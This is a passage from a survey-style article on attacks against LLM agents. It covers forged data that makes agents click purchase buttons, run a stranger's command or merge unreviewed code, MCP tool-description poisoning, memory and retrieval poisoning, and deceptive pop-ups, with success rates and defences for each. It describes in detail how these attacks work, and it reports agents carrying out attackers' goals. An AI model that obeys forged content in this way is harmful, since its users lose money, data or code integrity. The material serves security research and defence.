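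The researchers ran each case three times on two web agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some of the 3,168 runs, the attacker altered the user's instruction directly. A GPT-5 judge decided whether the agent had carried out the attacker's goal, and it agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

Indirect attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse. A model's result in one agent therefore poorly predicts its result in another.

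Attacks on sellers, such as distorting reviews or cancelling orders, succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs and disrupted the user's task in 35% to 39%. Attacks on users succeeded about half the time but disrupted the task in only about 19% of runs. Users are less likely to notice the attacks aimed at them because the agent often still does what they asked. For example, a user who checks that an order arrived would not see that the agent had also disclosed an address.

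Wang and colleagues describe harm to the platform as an almost universal by-product. This follows largely from their benchmark's labels, which count every indirect attack on a user or seller as harming the platform too.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much the attacks' success rate drops because agents get lost before reaching the malicious text. In one purchasing attack, BrowserUse did what the attacker wanted in 70.8% of runs when it started from the shop's homepage and in 97.2% when it started at the text. They conclude that their rates may understate the danger to more capable agents. That would be true if only navigation improved, but Guo and colleagues found that some newer models also resist the text much better once they have read it.

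### Fixed texts and attackers who adapt

A fixed text can fail because the agent never saw it, ignored it, refused it or gave up halfway. An attacker who can see which of these happened can change the part that failed. Developers can also train models to resist a published text, but a revised version may be unfamiliar to those models. Mou and colleagues found large differences even among fixed texts. On a measure based on automated checks of the environment's final state, an older style of attack scored 1.2% against GPT-5 and a newer one scored 59.1%.

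Chen and colleagues compared the texts supplied with two benchmarks against texts they revised after each failure. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

| Model | InjecAgent, fixed | InjecAgent, revised | AgentDojo, fixed | AgentDojo, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 11.6 | 17.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.0 | 44.8 | 16.1 | 26.5 |
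| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.6 | 64.5 | 26.3 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.2 | 90.3 | 32.9 | 47.8 |

Li and colleagues' InjecAgent attacks never worked on ten models, including GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7. These scores of zero showed that the models resisted those particular texts, but gave little evidence of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

Some of the gain in the table comes from having more attempts. To control for this, Huang and colleagues gave the same number of attempts to an adaptive attacker and one that chose at random. The adaptive attacker succeeded 20.36% of the time and the random one 15.24%. This gap is uncertain for individual models. On Qwen3-VL, the adaptive attacker scored 14.6% and the random one 11.6%, but the adaptive attacker averaged 12.6% over three repeated evaluations.

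Syros and colleagues report a much larger gap, with success rates of 86.7% for adapted texts and 20% for the fixed texts of WASP, an earlier benchmark. But they compared the two on goals that their own system had already achieved, which favours the adapted texts.

An attacker may not need feedback from the agent they want to attack. Guo and colleagues trained an attack system only against GPT-4o and then used it on GPT-5.4. It succeeded in 33.3% of 30 test cases, while three fixed attack texts placed in the same locations never worked. The agent completed as many of its users' tasks as it did without an attack, so its performance on those tasks did not reveal the attack.

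## Forged data that the agent takes for fact

Newer models often ignore or refuse commands in web pages and emails. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues described agent data injection, an attack that works even on models that never mistake a stranger's text for a command. It works because the agent only has to accept a forged fact, such as a false author name on a comment.

In agent data injection, the model is wrong about where a statement came from. It attributes a stranger's text to the mail service, the website or its own tools. Believing an ordinary lie, such as a seller's false product description, is a different mistake. Choi and colleagues mention research on résumés that contained made-up work experience, hidden from human readers, to sway a screening model. In that case, the model correctly treats the experience as something the applicant wrote but wrongly believes it.

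*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls problems like the résumé one judgment manipulation and proposes a condition for resisting them. The agent's decision, such as a ranking of products, should depend only on the parts of the untrusted data it must read that matter to the user's task, and should stay the same whatever irrelevant material an attacker adds. This condition does not fully address a forged author's name, because who wrote a comment often does matter to the task, and an agent that considers only relevant information will still go wrong if someone has forged some of it.

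### Why a model misreads the boundaries

Choi and colleagues call the punctuation and tags that mark the structure of an agent's retrieved text "delimiters", and describe them working at three levels. Fields, such as an email's sender and body, make up an object, such as the email. Objects sit inside a block that records one tool call and its reply. Only delimiters separate the email's trusted sender field from its untrusted body.

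Conventional software reads such text with a parser, a program that splits it up by fixed rules. Attackers have exploited parsers for decades. In SQL injection, someone types into a web form the character that ends a value in a database command, and the database runs whatever follows. Software commonly protects against this by escaping, which means marking any such character in a user's input as ordinary text. The parser always treats marked characters as text, so correctly escaped input cannot end the value early.

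A language model uses the text as a whole, rather than a fixed rule of this kind, to infer where one email ends and the next begins. Part of an email's body can look enough like a second email for the model to treat it as one. Escaping does not reliably prevent this, because the model still processes the suspicious characters along with the marks that should neutralise them. The error can occur even when the mail tool has done everything correctly and a parser would find the whole forgery inside the body field.

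Choi and colleagues call the technique probabilistic delimiter injection. Earlier delimiter attacks on language models copied the real delimiters exactly. This one also works with imitations that a parser would reject.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey from February 2026, had already described the underlying weakness, which is that untrusted input can mimic trusted input even when delimiters separate the two. But the survey treats everything a tool returns as untrusted, and an agent that applied this rule strictly could not rely on the sender's name in any email.

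Web page listings have even less protection than email. The web agents in the study did not escape the relevant characters, so a line in a customer's review could look exactly like a real entry. A parser that received only the listing would make the same mistake as the model, but it could still detect that two entries had the same identifier, which should never happen in a genuine listing.

This difference matters for deciding what to fix. When data is properly escaped, its structure arrives intact and the model misreads it. *Agent Data Injection*, an analysis by the Vietnamese technology company FPT IS, concludes that the flaw is not in the model, which "misunderstands nothing" because the structure was forged before it arrived. That is a reasonable description of the web page listings, but it is wrong for properly escaped data.

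### A wrong click, a command and an unreviewed merge

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on six products. In each case the attacker could post only what an ordinary user of the site could.

| What the attacker forged | What the user asked for | What the agent did | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The identity of a page element, in a product review | A summary of the reviews | Clicked the purchase button | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser |
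| The identity of an author, in a comment on a software bug | The fix suggested by the project's maintainer | Ran the attacker's command on the developer's machine | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |
| A record of past tool use, in the description of a code change | A review of the change, and a merge if it looked good | Merged malicious code without reading it | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |

In the first attack, the review contained a fake "read more" button with the identifier of the real purchase button. The model chose the fake button to finish summarising the reviews. The harness looked up the identifier in its map, which the attacker had not touched, and correctly clicked the matching element, the purchase button. Antigravity, Google's coding agent, can also browse the web and gives the model the coordinates of page elements. The researchers forged those coordinates too and made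 the agent click where they chose.

FPT IS describes a run in which Claude in Chrome, using the model Opus 4.8, recognised the trick just after falling for it. The agent identified the disguised purchase button and the planted review, and refused to click "OK" on the next screen. But the order had already gone through, and "OK" would only have dismissed the receipt.

The second attack exploits a precaution that careful developers take. Because anyone can comment on a bug report on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, these developers tell the agent to apply only a fix from the maintainer, the person responsible for the project. Choi and colleagues found that the coding agents generally followed this instruction and refused to run commands that strangers suggested. The attacker therefore wrote a comment whose text appeared to contain a second comment by a maintainer,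 although GitHub's record of who wrote what remained accurate.

This demonstration differs from instruction injection, even though the forged comment recommends a command, because the user had asked the agent to follow the maintainer's advice. Falsely believing that the maintainer wrote the comment was enough to make the agent run a command it would have refused under the attacker's own name.

The third attack forges part of the agent's own history. When a developer asks an agent to review a proposed change, the agent normally reads the description, then calls a tool to fetch the code. The attacker's description included a false record of that tool call and a harmless-looking result. The model treated the code as already fetched, reviewed the harmless version and had the real one merged. A forged record can imitate the output of any tool, so Choi and colleagues consider it more powerful than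 a single forged name or identifier. They suggest that an attacker could invent price comparisons for a shopping agent, though they did not test this.

The coding agents asked for approval before acting, but the developer saw an account of the action that rested on the same forged facts.

Choi and colleagues also fooled assistants connected to email and chat. ChatGPT and Claude named the wrong sender when users asked who sent a message. Claude Code, connected to the workplace chat service Slack, attributed an ordinary member's message to the channel's administrator. These attacks produced false answers, not unintended actions, although a user might well act on a message that seemed to come from an administrator.

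Choi and colleagues give no success rates for the products, so the demonstrations show that the attacks can work but not how often.

### Why Atlas resisted, and what vendors have done

The click attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. The three vulnerable web agents number page elements in order, so an attacker can predict the purchase button's identifier. Atlas assigns random identifiers when it reads the page, and a forged button with the wrong identifier does not lead to the purchase button.

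The protection seems to come from this design choice rather than from a model that is better at recognising forgeries. When Choi and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's models separately, with predictable identifiers, both accepted the forged page element every time. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was also vulnerable to the other two attacks, which don't rely on element identifiers.

The researchers reported the vulnerabilities to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nanobrowser before submitting their paper. The three large companies acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper came out. The researchers sent the reports in January 2026, according to FPT IS, which relays reporting by The Hacker News. Six months later, Choi told The Hacker News that the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned".

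The click attack also kept working through at least one round of new models. In *Agent Data Injection*, a post on the research group's website, Choi wrote that it still worked on Claude in Chrome with Opus 4.8. FPT IS dates this re-test to July 2026 and says the attack also worked on Claude Sonnet 5.

As of November 2026, the research posts of CompSec Lab, Choi's group at Seoul National University, had not mentioned a fix. This is weak evidence that the products are still vulnerable, since a vendor could change its agent without telling the researchers. Newer models have also come out since the re-test, including Claude Sonnet 5.5.

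### Six models without an agent around them

Choi and colleagues tested how often models misread boundaries by giving six models tool replies and asking them simple questions. Of the 157 test cases, 112 used JSON, a common text format that pairs field names with values, and covered calendar events, cloud files, emails, paper reviews, and GitHub issues and comments. The other 45 were page listings in Nanobrowser's format. Most of the JSON came from real services, with personal details removed, but the researchers made up the paper reviews and the page listings.

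Some questions asked for a single value, such as who wrote the first comment. Others required reading the whole reply, such as how many events a calendar contained. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's data. The model had no tools to act with, so these rates measure misreading rather than unintended actions.

| Model | Success on JSON (%) | Success on page data (%) |
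|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3 | 93.3 |

The models differ by only 12 percentage points on JSON. They differ much more on page data, but those results probably come from few attacks. All six percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that only about 15 of the page cases had an attack version. If so, a single attack changes a model's rate by almost seven points. Even then, the gap between 33% and 100% would be hard to explain by chance.

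According to FPT IS, the researchers believe that upgrading to a more capable model will not solve the problem, because it reads page structure the same way. The table partly supports this. The larger Claude and Gemini models did better than the smaller ones, especially on page data, but the forgeries still succeeded against them about a third of the time. GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5-mini.

Models can also misread structured data when nobody is attacking. In that case, they answered 81.2% to 84.8% of the JSON questions and at least 97.8% of the page questions correctly. Yet some of them were far more vulnerable to forged page data than to forged JSON. Accuracy on unforged data is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will resist forged data.

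Choi and colleagues then varied the forgeries on GPT-5.2. With JSON, replacing the imitation punctuation with other characters, including some quite unlike the real ones, made little difference, and the success rate stayed between 35.8% and 43.3%. The choice of characters mattered more with page data, where forgeries with the real punctuation always worked and those with substitutes worked 20.0% to 53.3% of the time.

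Whether the forged record was complete mattered more with JSON. Across the six models, complete records succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for forged fields that did not form a valid record. The models apparently respond more to the overall shape of a record than to particular characters, so the attack is hard to stop by blocking a short list of characters.

### Random identifiers and stripped characters

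Choi and colleagues tested two ways of protecting the boundaries. The first generalises what Atlas does. It adds a random six-character tag to each JSON field name, or uses random tags as the identifiers of page elements, so that an attacker writing a review in advance cannot know them. For JSON, the researchers also instructed the model to trust only fields with the correct tag. The second defence strips any text a stranger may have written of punctuation that could pass for a delimiter.

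The table gives the range across the six models. Accuracy is the share of questions the models answered correctly when there was no attack.

| Defence | JSON: attack success (%) | JSON: accuracy (%) | Page data: attack success (%) | Page data: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3–43.3 | 81.2–84.8 | 33.3–100.0 | 97.8–100.0 |
| Random tags, attacker does not guess | 0.0–3.0 | 74.1–83.9 | 0.0 | 97.8–100.0 |
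| Random tags, attacker guesses correctly | 0.0–3.0 | 74.1–83.9 | 60.0–100.0 | 97.8–100.0 |
| Characters stripped | 0.0–3.0 | 67.9–72.3 | 0.0–26.7 | 67.2–80.6 |

Random tags reduced accuracy only slightly for most models, though Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 81.2% to 74.1% on JSON. They stopped the page attack completely unless the attacker had the right tag. With that tag, the attack succeeded more often than it had against ordinary numbering on all four models where there was room for an increase. On Claude Opus 4.5, success rose from 33.3% to 73.3%. Perhaps a random-looking identifier makes a forged entry more convincing, but the study does not test this. An attacker is very unlikely to guess six random characters, so the practical danger is that they find out the tags some other way.

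The JSON result is harder to explain. With a correct guess, the forged fields had the same tag as the real ones, so the defence should have failed there too, but the attack's success rate stayed at 3.0% or less. The tags' unpredictability cannot explain this. The added instruction may have made the models read field boundaries more carefully, in which case some of the benefit attributed to random tags comes from the instruction. Testing the instruction without the tags would help to settle this.

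Stripping characters blocked most attacks but made the data less useful, because agents often need to read web addresses and file paths, which contain the same punctuation as the forgeries. On page data, GPT-5.2's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 97.8% to 68.3%. Even with the characters stripped, 26.7% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded. Choi and colleagues consider the defence impractical, and the drop in accuracy supports their view.

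Random tags were less effective when the model worked as an agent. In the tests on GPT-5.2 described below, they reduced successful attacks from 49.1% to 28.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only from 86.5% to 83.3%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent used as a whole. For example, an agent adding up a month's transactions included an invented one even though its tag was wrong. The tags worked much better when the agent had to find one specific field.

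Random tags also need a field name or identifier to attach to, so they cannot protect formatted plain text, one of the two forms in which the coding agents received GitHub comments.

### Commands and forged facts on the same model

Choi and colleagues extended AgentDojo, the test environment for tool-using agents, to compare the two kinds of injection. They used 96 of its user tasks, which involve office work, Slack, banking and travel. They kept its 935 instruction injections and added 108 data injections, about half of them in the office tasks. They ran GPT-5.2 in a simple agent with no defences beyond the model's own training.

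The instruction injections succeeded in two of 935 attacks (0.2%), and the data injections in 53 of 108 (49.1%). With seven kinds of defence added to the agent, the success rate was at most 0.7% for instruction injections and ranged from zero to 50.0% for data injections.

The gap is far too large to be chance. A model can be very good at resisting a well-known set of injected commands and still accept forged facts about half the time. However, the gap does not establish that data injection is hundreds of times more effective than instruction injection in general, because the two sets of attacks differ in more than the mistake they exploit.

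The instruction injections were fixed texts that had been public since 2024, while the data injections were new to the model. Chen and colleagues' results with revised texts on AgentDojo suggest that a persistent attacker would succeed against GPT-5.2 more than 0.2% of the time.

Anthropic tested Claude in Chrome against an attacker that tries and combines many known prompt injection techniques. The attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 8.0% of attempts without additional safeguards and in 1.4% with improved ones. These figures come from a different model and agent, so they cannot replace the 0.2%, but they suggest that the true gap is smaller than the comparison implies. It is probably still large. The data injections might also have succeeded more often if the researchers had revised them after each failure.

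The attacker's goals differed as well. A data injection corrupts a fact that the user's task already depends on, while AgentDojo's instruction injections are meant to add a separate goal. Wang and colleagues found that shopping agents were much more likely to do what an attacker wanted when it was close to what the user had asked for. Some of the 49-point gap may therefore reflect how close the attacker's goals were to the users' tasks. A fairer comparison would pursue the same goal in the same task, once with a command and once with a forged fact.

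The definition of success also covers more than unintended actions. The researchers checked the agent's final answers as well as its tool calls and the state of the simulated environment, so some of the 53 successes could be cases in which the agent only told the user something false. The researchers do not report how many, which makes 49.1% an upper limit on the rate of action injection in this test.

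Choi and colleagues ran the full agent only on GPT-5.2. All the tool replies in this test were in JSON, and on that format GPT-5.2 was the second most vulnerable of the six models, though the others were not far behind. The same agent with Gemini 3 Pro might do somewhat better, but there is little reason to expect it to be safe. Models released since then could differ more, especially if their developers have started training them on forged records.

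All of these results assume that the attacker knows how the agent formats its data. This is realistic for many products, because the code is public or the agent shows the format to any user. Tool-call records are harder to imitate because their format exists only on the vendor's servers. The researchers had to jailbreak the models to learn it, which they acknowledge is not guaranteed to work. The attack that merged unreviewed code depends on this step, so it is probably the hardest of the three to carry out. The false product review needs only a format that an attacker can study on their own computer.

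## Corrupted tool lists, memories and retrieved records

A forged review can mislead an agent only if the agent reads it during its task. Other inputs are already in place when the task begins. The harness usually gives the model a list of the tools it may call, and many agents add notes from earlier sessions or records from a database. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, write the agent's context in a way that separates these sources:

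cₜ = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ)

Here p is the user's request, d is outside data such as a web page, k is fixed knowledge and h is the stored history. An attacker who changes d needs the agent to visit the altered page. A change to k or h can persist when the user starts a different task.

### How an agent picks a tool

An agent with a handful of tools can read all their descriptions, but one with thousands has to search them first. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, describe two steps:

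Dₖ = Top-k(q; D)

d* = E(q, Dₖ)

D is the library of tool descriptions and q is the task. A retriever scores each description by how close its meaning is to the task's and returns the k closest. The model E then chooses one of them, d*, before any tool has run, so the choice depends on what each tool's author wrote about it.

In Shi and colleagues' attack, ToolHijacker, the attacker publishes a single tool. The attacker knows which kind of task to target but cannot see the other tools, the retriever, the model or the user's wording, and so develops the tool's description on a substitute system. One part of the description gets the tool retrieved, and the other gets it chosen. In a test on GPT-4o, a tool with only the first part in its description always reached the final five, but the model chose it 5% of the time. With both parts, the model chose it 99% of the time.

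The researchers tested eight models on seven tasks from each of two tool collections, using 100 wordings of each task. The version of the attack that needed no model weights made GPT-4o choose the malicious tool in 96.43% of cases from a library of 199 tools and in 85.14% from a library of 9,650. Across both versions of the attack, the lowest rate for any model was 70.00%, for Claude 3 Haiku. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier. An attack counted as successful if the model named the attacker's tool, whether or not that tool would then do any harm.

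### Poisoned descriptions in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The user connects the agent to one or more servers, which are programs that offer tools. The agent requests a list from each server that gives every tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it takes. A framework, the ready-made code around the model, copies these lists into the model's context. When the model calls a tool, the server runs it and returns the result.

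MCP does not limit the length or content of a tool's description, so a description can include instructions about other tools. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email a colleague. Text in the description of an unrelated tool leads the model to change the recipient. The agent sends the message with the genuine email tool and never calls the poisoned tool, so restricting that tool's permissions does not help.

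They built 1,348 cases of this kind around 45 real servers. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, and 72.8% of the time on o1-mini. No model refused in more than 3% of cases. These figures count the calls that models proposed and don't measure what would have happened if the calls had run.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested attacks on agents whose tools were actually run. The attacker controls one server that the user has installed alongside legitimate ones. In July 2026, the researchers tried 45 attacks on 18 models, each in up to 12 setups (eleven frameworks and OpenAI's API without a framework). An attack counted as successful if the agent made a call that served the attacker's goal, such as reading a planted secret, or if the attacker's address received a request.

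By that criterion, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded. The secret verifiably reached the attacker in 255 cases, about 3% of the total. The 3% figure understates the danger because about half of the successful attacks ended in calls to dummy tools that could not transmit anything.

Attack success depended far more on the model than on the framework. Only 0.4% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, compared with 49.7% against Amazon Nova Pro. Nine of the twelve setups had success rates between 23% and 26%, and none of the frameworks inspected the descriptions. The exceptions had incidental causes. Pydantic AI (16.6%) rejects tools with duplicate names, which blocked some attacks, and AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls the attacks required.

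The 2026 results do not support a general rule that more capable models are more vulnerable, although Wang, Gao and colleagues had concluded that they often are because they follow instructions better. Anthropic's three newest models in the test all stayed below 2%, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% for two older ones, but Mistral Large 3 (43.7%) did worse than Mistral Large 2 (21.6%). Training against such attacks probably explains more of the difference than capability does. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 made the call even though it had identified the text as a prompt injection.

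Better models also help less when the weakness is in the protocol. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) covers tools that web pages offer to visiting agents. On three newer models, attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description got the agent to call the malicious tool in 0% to 78% of cases, depending on the attack and the model. Attacks on the protocol itself worked in 82% to 100% of cases.

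The agent reads a poisoned tool description every time it loads the server's list, until someone removes the server. Approving a tool once gives little protection because the server can change the description afterwards, as Shi and colleagues note. Real cases seem to have been rare in 2025. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified six suspicious descriptions in one public registry, four of which were demonstrations.

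### Records from a database

In retrieval-augmented generation, an application searches a database for records that resemble the user's request and adds them to the model's input. Zhang and colleagues published an attack on this process in December 2024. The malicious user can only send text to the application and adds nothing to its database. A harmless-looking request makes the application fetch particular records from that database, and the model combines the request and the records into a harmful plan. The idea comes from return-oriented programming, in which an attacker makes a program run fragments of its own code in a damaging order.

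The AI² attack produced harmful plans in 84.30% of attempts on average across code generators, medical assistants and tools that write database queries. It got past dedicated defences 59.45% of the time, since the request itself contained little for them to flag. The attack does not persist, so the attacker has to send a new request each time.

Zhang and colleagues did not consider attacks that add false records, reasoning that outsiders cannot contaminate a well-maintained database. A few months later, an attack called MINJA cast doubt on this. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), MINJA uses only ordinary queries to make an agent store misleading records of its own reasoning, which the agent later retrieves for another user. The records entered the store in 98.2% of attempts, and the attack achieved its goal in 76.8%.

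Some records come from people with an interest in the outcome. For example, an agent comparing products reads what each provider has written about its own product. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), the attacker was a provider who controlled only that content. The provider could not see the user's information, alter the factual product records or change the agent's permissions. In the content, it instructed the agent to favour its product, connect the product to whatever the agent knew about the user and offer help with the next steps.

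GPT-5 acted as the assistant in three test environments, and six models, including GPT-5, simulated the users. The table shows how often the simulated user approved the provider's product, averaged over the six models.

| Environment | Neutral content (%) | Steering content (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5 | 86.9 | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9 | 62.8 | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0 | 60.6 | 33.7 |

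Connecting the product to the user made the biggest difference. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, approval was 43.8% when the content only promoted the product and 79.9% when it also told the agent to draw on the user's information. The agent has this information, so it can tailor the pitch to the user even though the provider knows nothing about them. The same text can therefore be used on every user whose agent reads it while it stays in the listing.

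The influence could also last through a conversation. In 25 longer tasks, such as deciding whether to take on an unpaid role, GPT-5 supported the provider's goal at some point in 92% of conversations, compared with 32% without the steering content. Full approval rose only from two conversations (8%) to six (24%). Real people may be harder or easier to sway than the simulated users, and every product met the user's basic requirements. The users made the final choice themselves, so whether this is action injection depends on whether they would still accept the recommendation after learning who had shaped it.

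### Planted plans and false memories

A language model does not remember earlier sessions, so the software around it saves notes and puts some of them into later contexts. The software may also save a plan for the current task, which the agent consults after each step.

Patlan and colleagues tested two agents, BrowserUse and Agent-E, both running on GPT-4o, against an attacker who could edit these stores directly. The attacker could not change the user's request, the developer's prompt or anything the browser displayed. Planted steps that fitted the user's task made Agent-E give the attacker's preferred answer to 94.7% of opinion questions and 18.7% of factual ones. When the attacker wanted private data sent to an outside site, steps unrelated to the user's task never worked, but steps that led gradually from that task to the attacker's goal worked 53.3% of the time.

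In a second set of 45 browsing tasks, defences that marked web content as data stopped most ordinary prompt injections. Attacks that planted plans and memories still leaked private data in 46% of attempts on Agent-E and 63% on BrowserUse. This is unsurprising, since the defences covered web content and the attacker had written to the agent's stored plans and memories. Access to those is harder to get than a forum account. Patlan and colleagues suggest an attacker could get it through insecure files on the user's device, a third-party cloud service or a compromised browser extension.

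An earlier attack by some of the same researchers needed only prompt injection to put false entries into the shared history of ElizaOS, a platform for financial agents. The agent later retrieved the entries in sessions with other users and sent those users' cryptocurrency to the attacker.

Studies from 2026 mostly assume an attacker who can only publish content. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), a user asks an agent about a document, and the agent saves a rule hidden in it. When the user later asks for a calendar event, the agent follows the rule and adds the attacker's account as a guest. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store invented facts about their users.

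*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways in which outside content becomes memory. The agent may obey an instruction to remember something, or save content because it has a standing policy of keeping useful information. It may also include the content when it summarises a long session, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. In tests on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, the attacker's content entered memory in 50.46% of attempts on average and resurfaced in a later session in 41.05%.

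Defences against prompt injection missed some of these attacks because the content contained no command. A false fact or an invented record of a past success can look like what the agent is supposed to save. *MemPoison* (2026) found that checking each note as the agent writes it was much less effective against notes that do harm only when combined with others or when a later condition is met.

### From a stored note to a later action

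OpenClaw is an assistant that runs on the user's own computer, with tools for tasks such as sending messages and editing files. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) presents a benchmark for it. The attacker in this benchmark cannot see the model's internals or the developer's prompt, but can influence requests, outside content and tool replies.

One test put the attacker's text in a tool's reply at the first step and counted the attack as successful if the agent called the attacker's chosen tool at the second step. The strongest attack succeeded in 52.7% to 66.8% of trials on three older models. With the better of two defences, it succeeded in 17.1% to 22.0%.

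Another test used 40 cases in which the attacker, writing through the user's channel, told the agent to change an entry in its long-term memory. The agent did so in 60.4% to 71.5% of cases, and the best defence lowered this to between 17.3% and 20.4%. Wang, Xu and colleagues define persistence as harm after the attacker has stopped injecting, but in their memory results they counted changed entries, not later harm.

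Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed the whole sequence. Two lines describe the cycle they studied:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, sₜ)

rₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

After session t, the memory system U updates the old memory Mₜ₋₁ with a record of the session, sₜ. Before each session, the retrieval step ρ selects the notes rₜ that seem relevant to the user's request xₜ. Malicious text therefore works only if U keeps it, ρ selects it and the model then follows it.

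The researchers added one malicious text to a tool's reply in the first session and let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The table shows their results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, on sequences of 3 to 35 sessions. "Stored" includes fragments and paraphrases.

| Memory system | Stored (% of runs) | Retrieved (% of later tasks) | Attacker's goal carried out (% of later tasks) | Same, with text revised for the memory system |
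|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 |

Storage rates alone are a poor guide to harm. Graphiti stored the attacker's text almost every time, but the agent carried out the attacker's goal in fewer than one in ten later tasks, even when the attacker had revised the text. OpenClaw's write rates may overstate later harm in the same way.

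The text also spread in all five systems. An agent that acted on a malicious note could save a record of doing so, which then served as a second copy, so deleting the original would not have removed the attack.

The attack was less effective when the memory already held around 50 earlier conversations from ordinary use. The agent then carried out the attacker's goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But with Memora, it did so at least once in 45.2% of runs, so a low rate per task can still add up for someone who uses an assistant every day.

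### Whether these are attacks on perception

Researchers define an agent's perception differently. In *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*, Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026) treat attacks through the environment, memory and tools as separate but overlapping families. Patlan and colleagues also separate memory from the layer that takes in requests and outside data, but Wang, Xu and colleagues count retrieved memories as part of what the agent observes at each step.

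How the content got into the store seems a better guide to whether something is a perception attack. A web page that plants a false memory is a delayed perception attack, because the agent first had to read the page. A tool description also comes from outside, and the agent reads it before the task begins. Someone who edits a stored plan bypasses perception and tampers with the agent itself, which is closer to an ordinary break-in. AI² is the hardest to describe as a perception attack, since the records are genuine and the attacker manipulates only the request.

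The delay makes an attack harder to trace. An agent that adds a stranger to a calendar event may be acting on a document it read weeks earlier, while the current session contains only a note from its own memory. Dash and colleagues report that current systems cannot robustly track where a stored entry came from. This is why a saved rule can evade the origin-based defence that Chang and colleagues describe.

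## Images and page elements that steer what the agent selects

Many agents work from screenshots as well as text, so an attacker who controls something visible on the screen can influence them in three ways. The attacker can put readable text in an image, such as a command inside a picture of a document. They can add a deceptive page element, such as a false form field or a pop-up whose button leads somewhere unexpected. Or they can slightly alter an image's pixels to change which item the model chooses, without adding a readable message.

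A filter can look for commands in readable text, and software can check where a button leads. An altered photograph offers neither clue.

### Pop-ups, form fields and patches in 2024 and 2025

Most early studies put instructions on the page. In 2024, Zhang, Yu and Yang showed agents pop-ups that told them where to click, and counted any click on a pop-up as a successful attack. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* that adding a warning about pop-ups to the agent's prompt gave little or no protection. The environmental injection attack (EIA), also from 2024, relied on false form fields.

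Some later attacks used text that people would struggle to see. In 2025, the browser company Brave reported that the AI browser Comet had processed faint instructions in screenshots. The security firm Trail of Bits hid instructions in images so that the text became legible only after software shrank the images.

Other researchers altered images without adding a message. VWA-Adv (2024) changed one picture on a web page to steer how the model described it. In 2025, Aichberger and colleagues used "malicious image patches" against agents that operate a whole computer.

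### Pop-ups with an innocent message

An obvious command in a pop-up is fairly easy to detect. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues therefore wrote pop-ups that looked routine, such as a check that the visitor is human, a request to sign in again or an offer to send notifications. Each had a button whose destination was only in the page's code, so screenshots never showed it. Clicking the button either downloaded a file or opened a page that asked for a password or a permission.

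The researchers built 360 such pages from ten websites. They tested two agents, both running on the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B. One saw only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's elements. Without a defence, the screenshot agent completed the harmful step in 92.0% of runs and the other agent in 89.3%. Three sets of published warnings, added to the agents' prompts, did not lower either rate.

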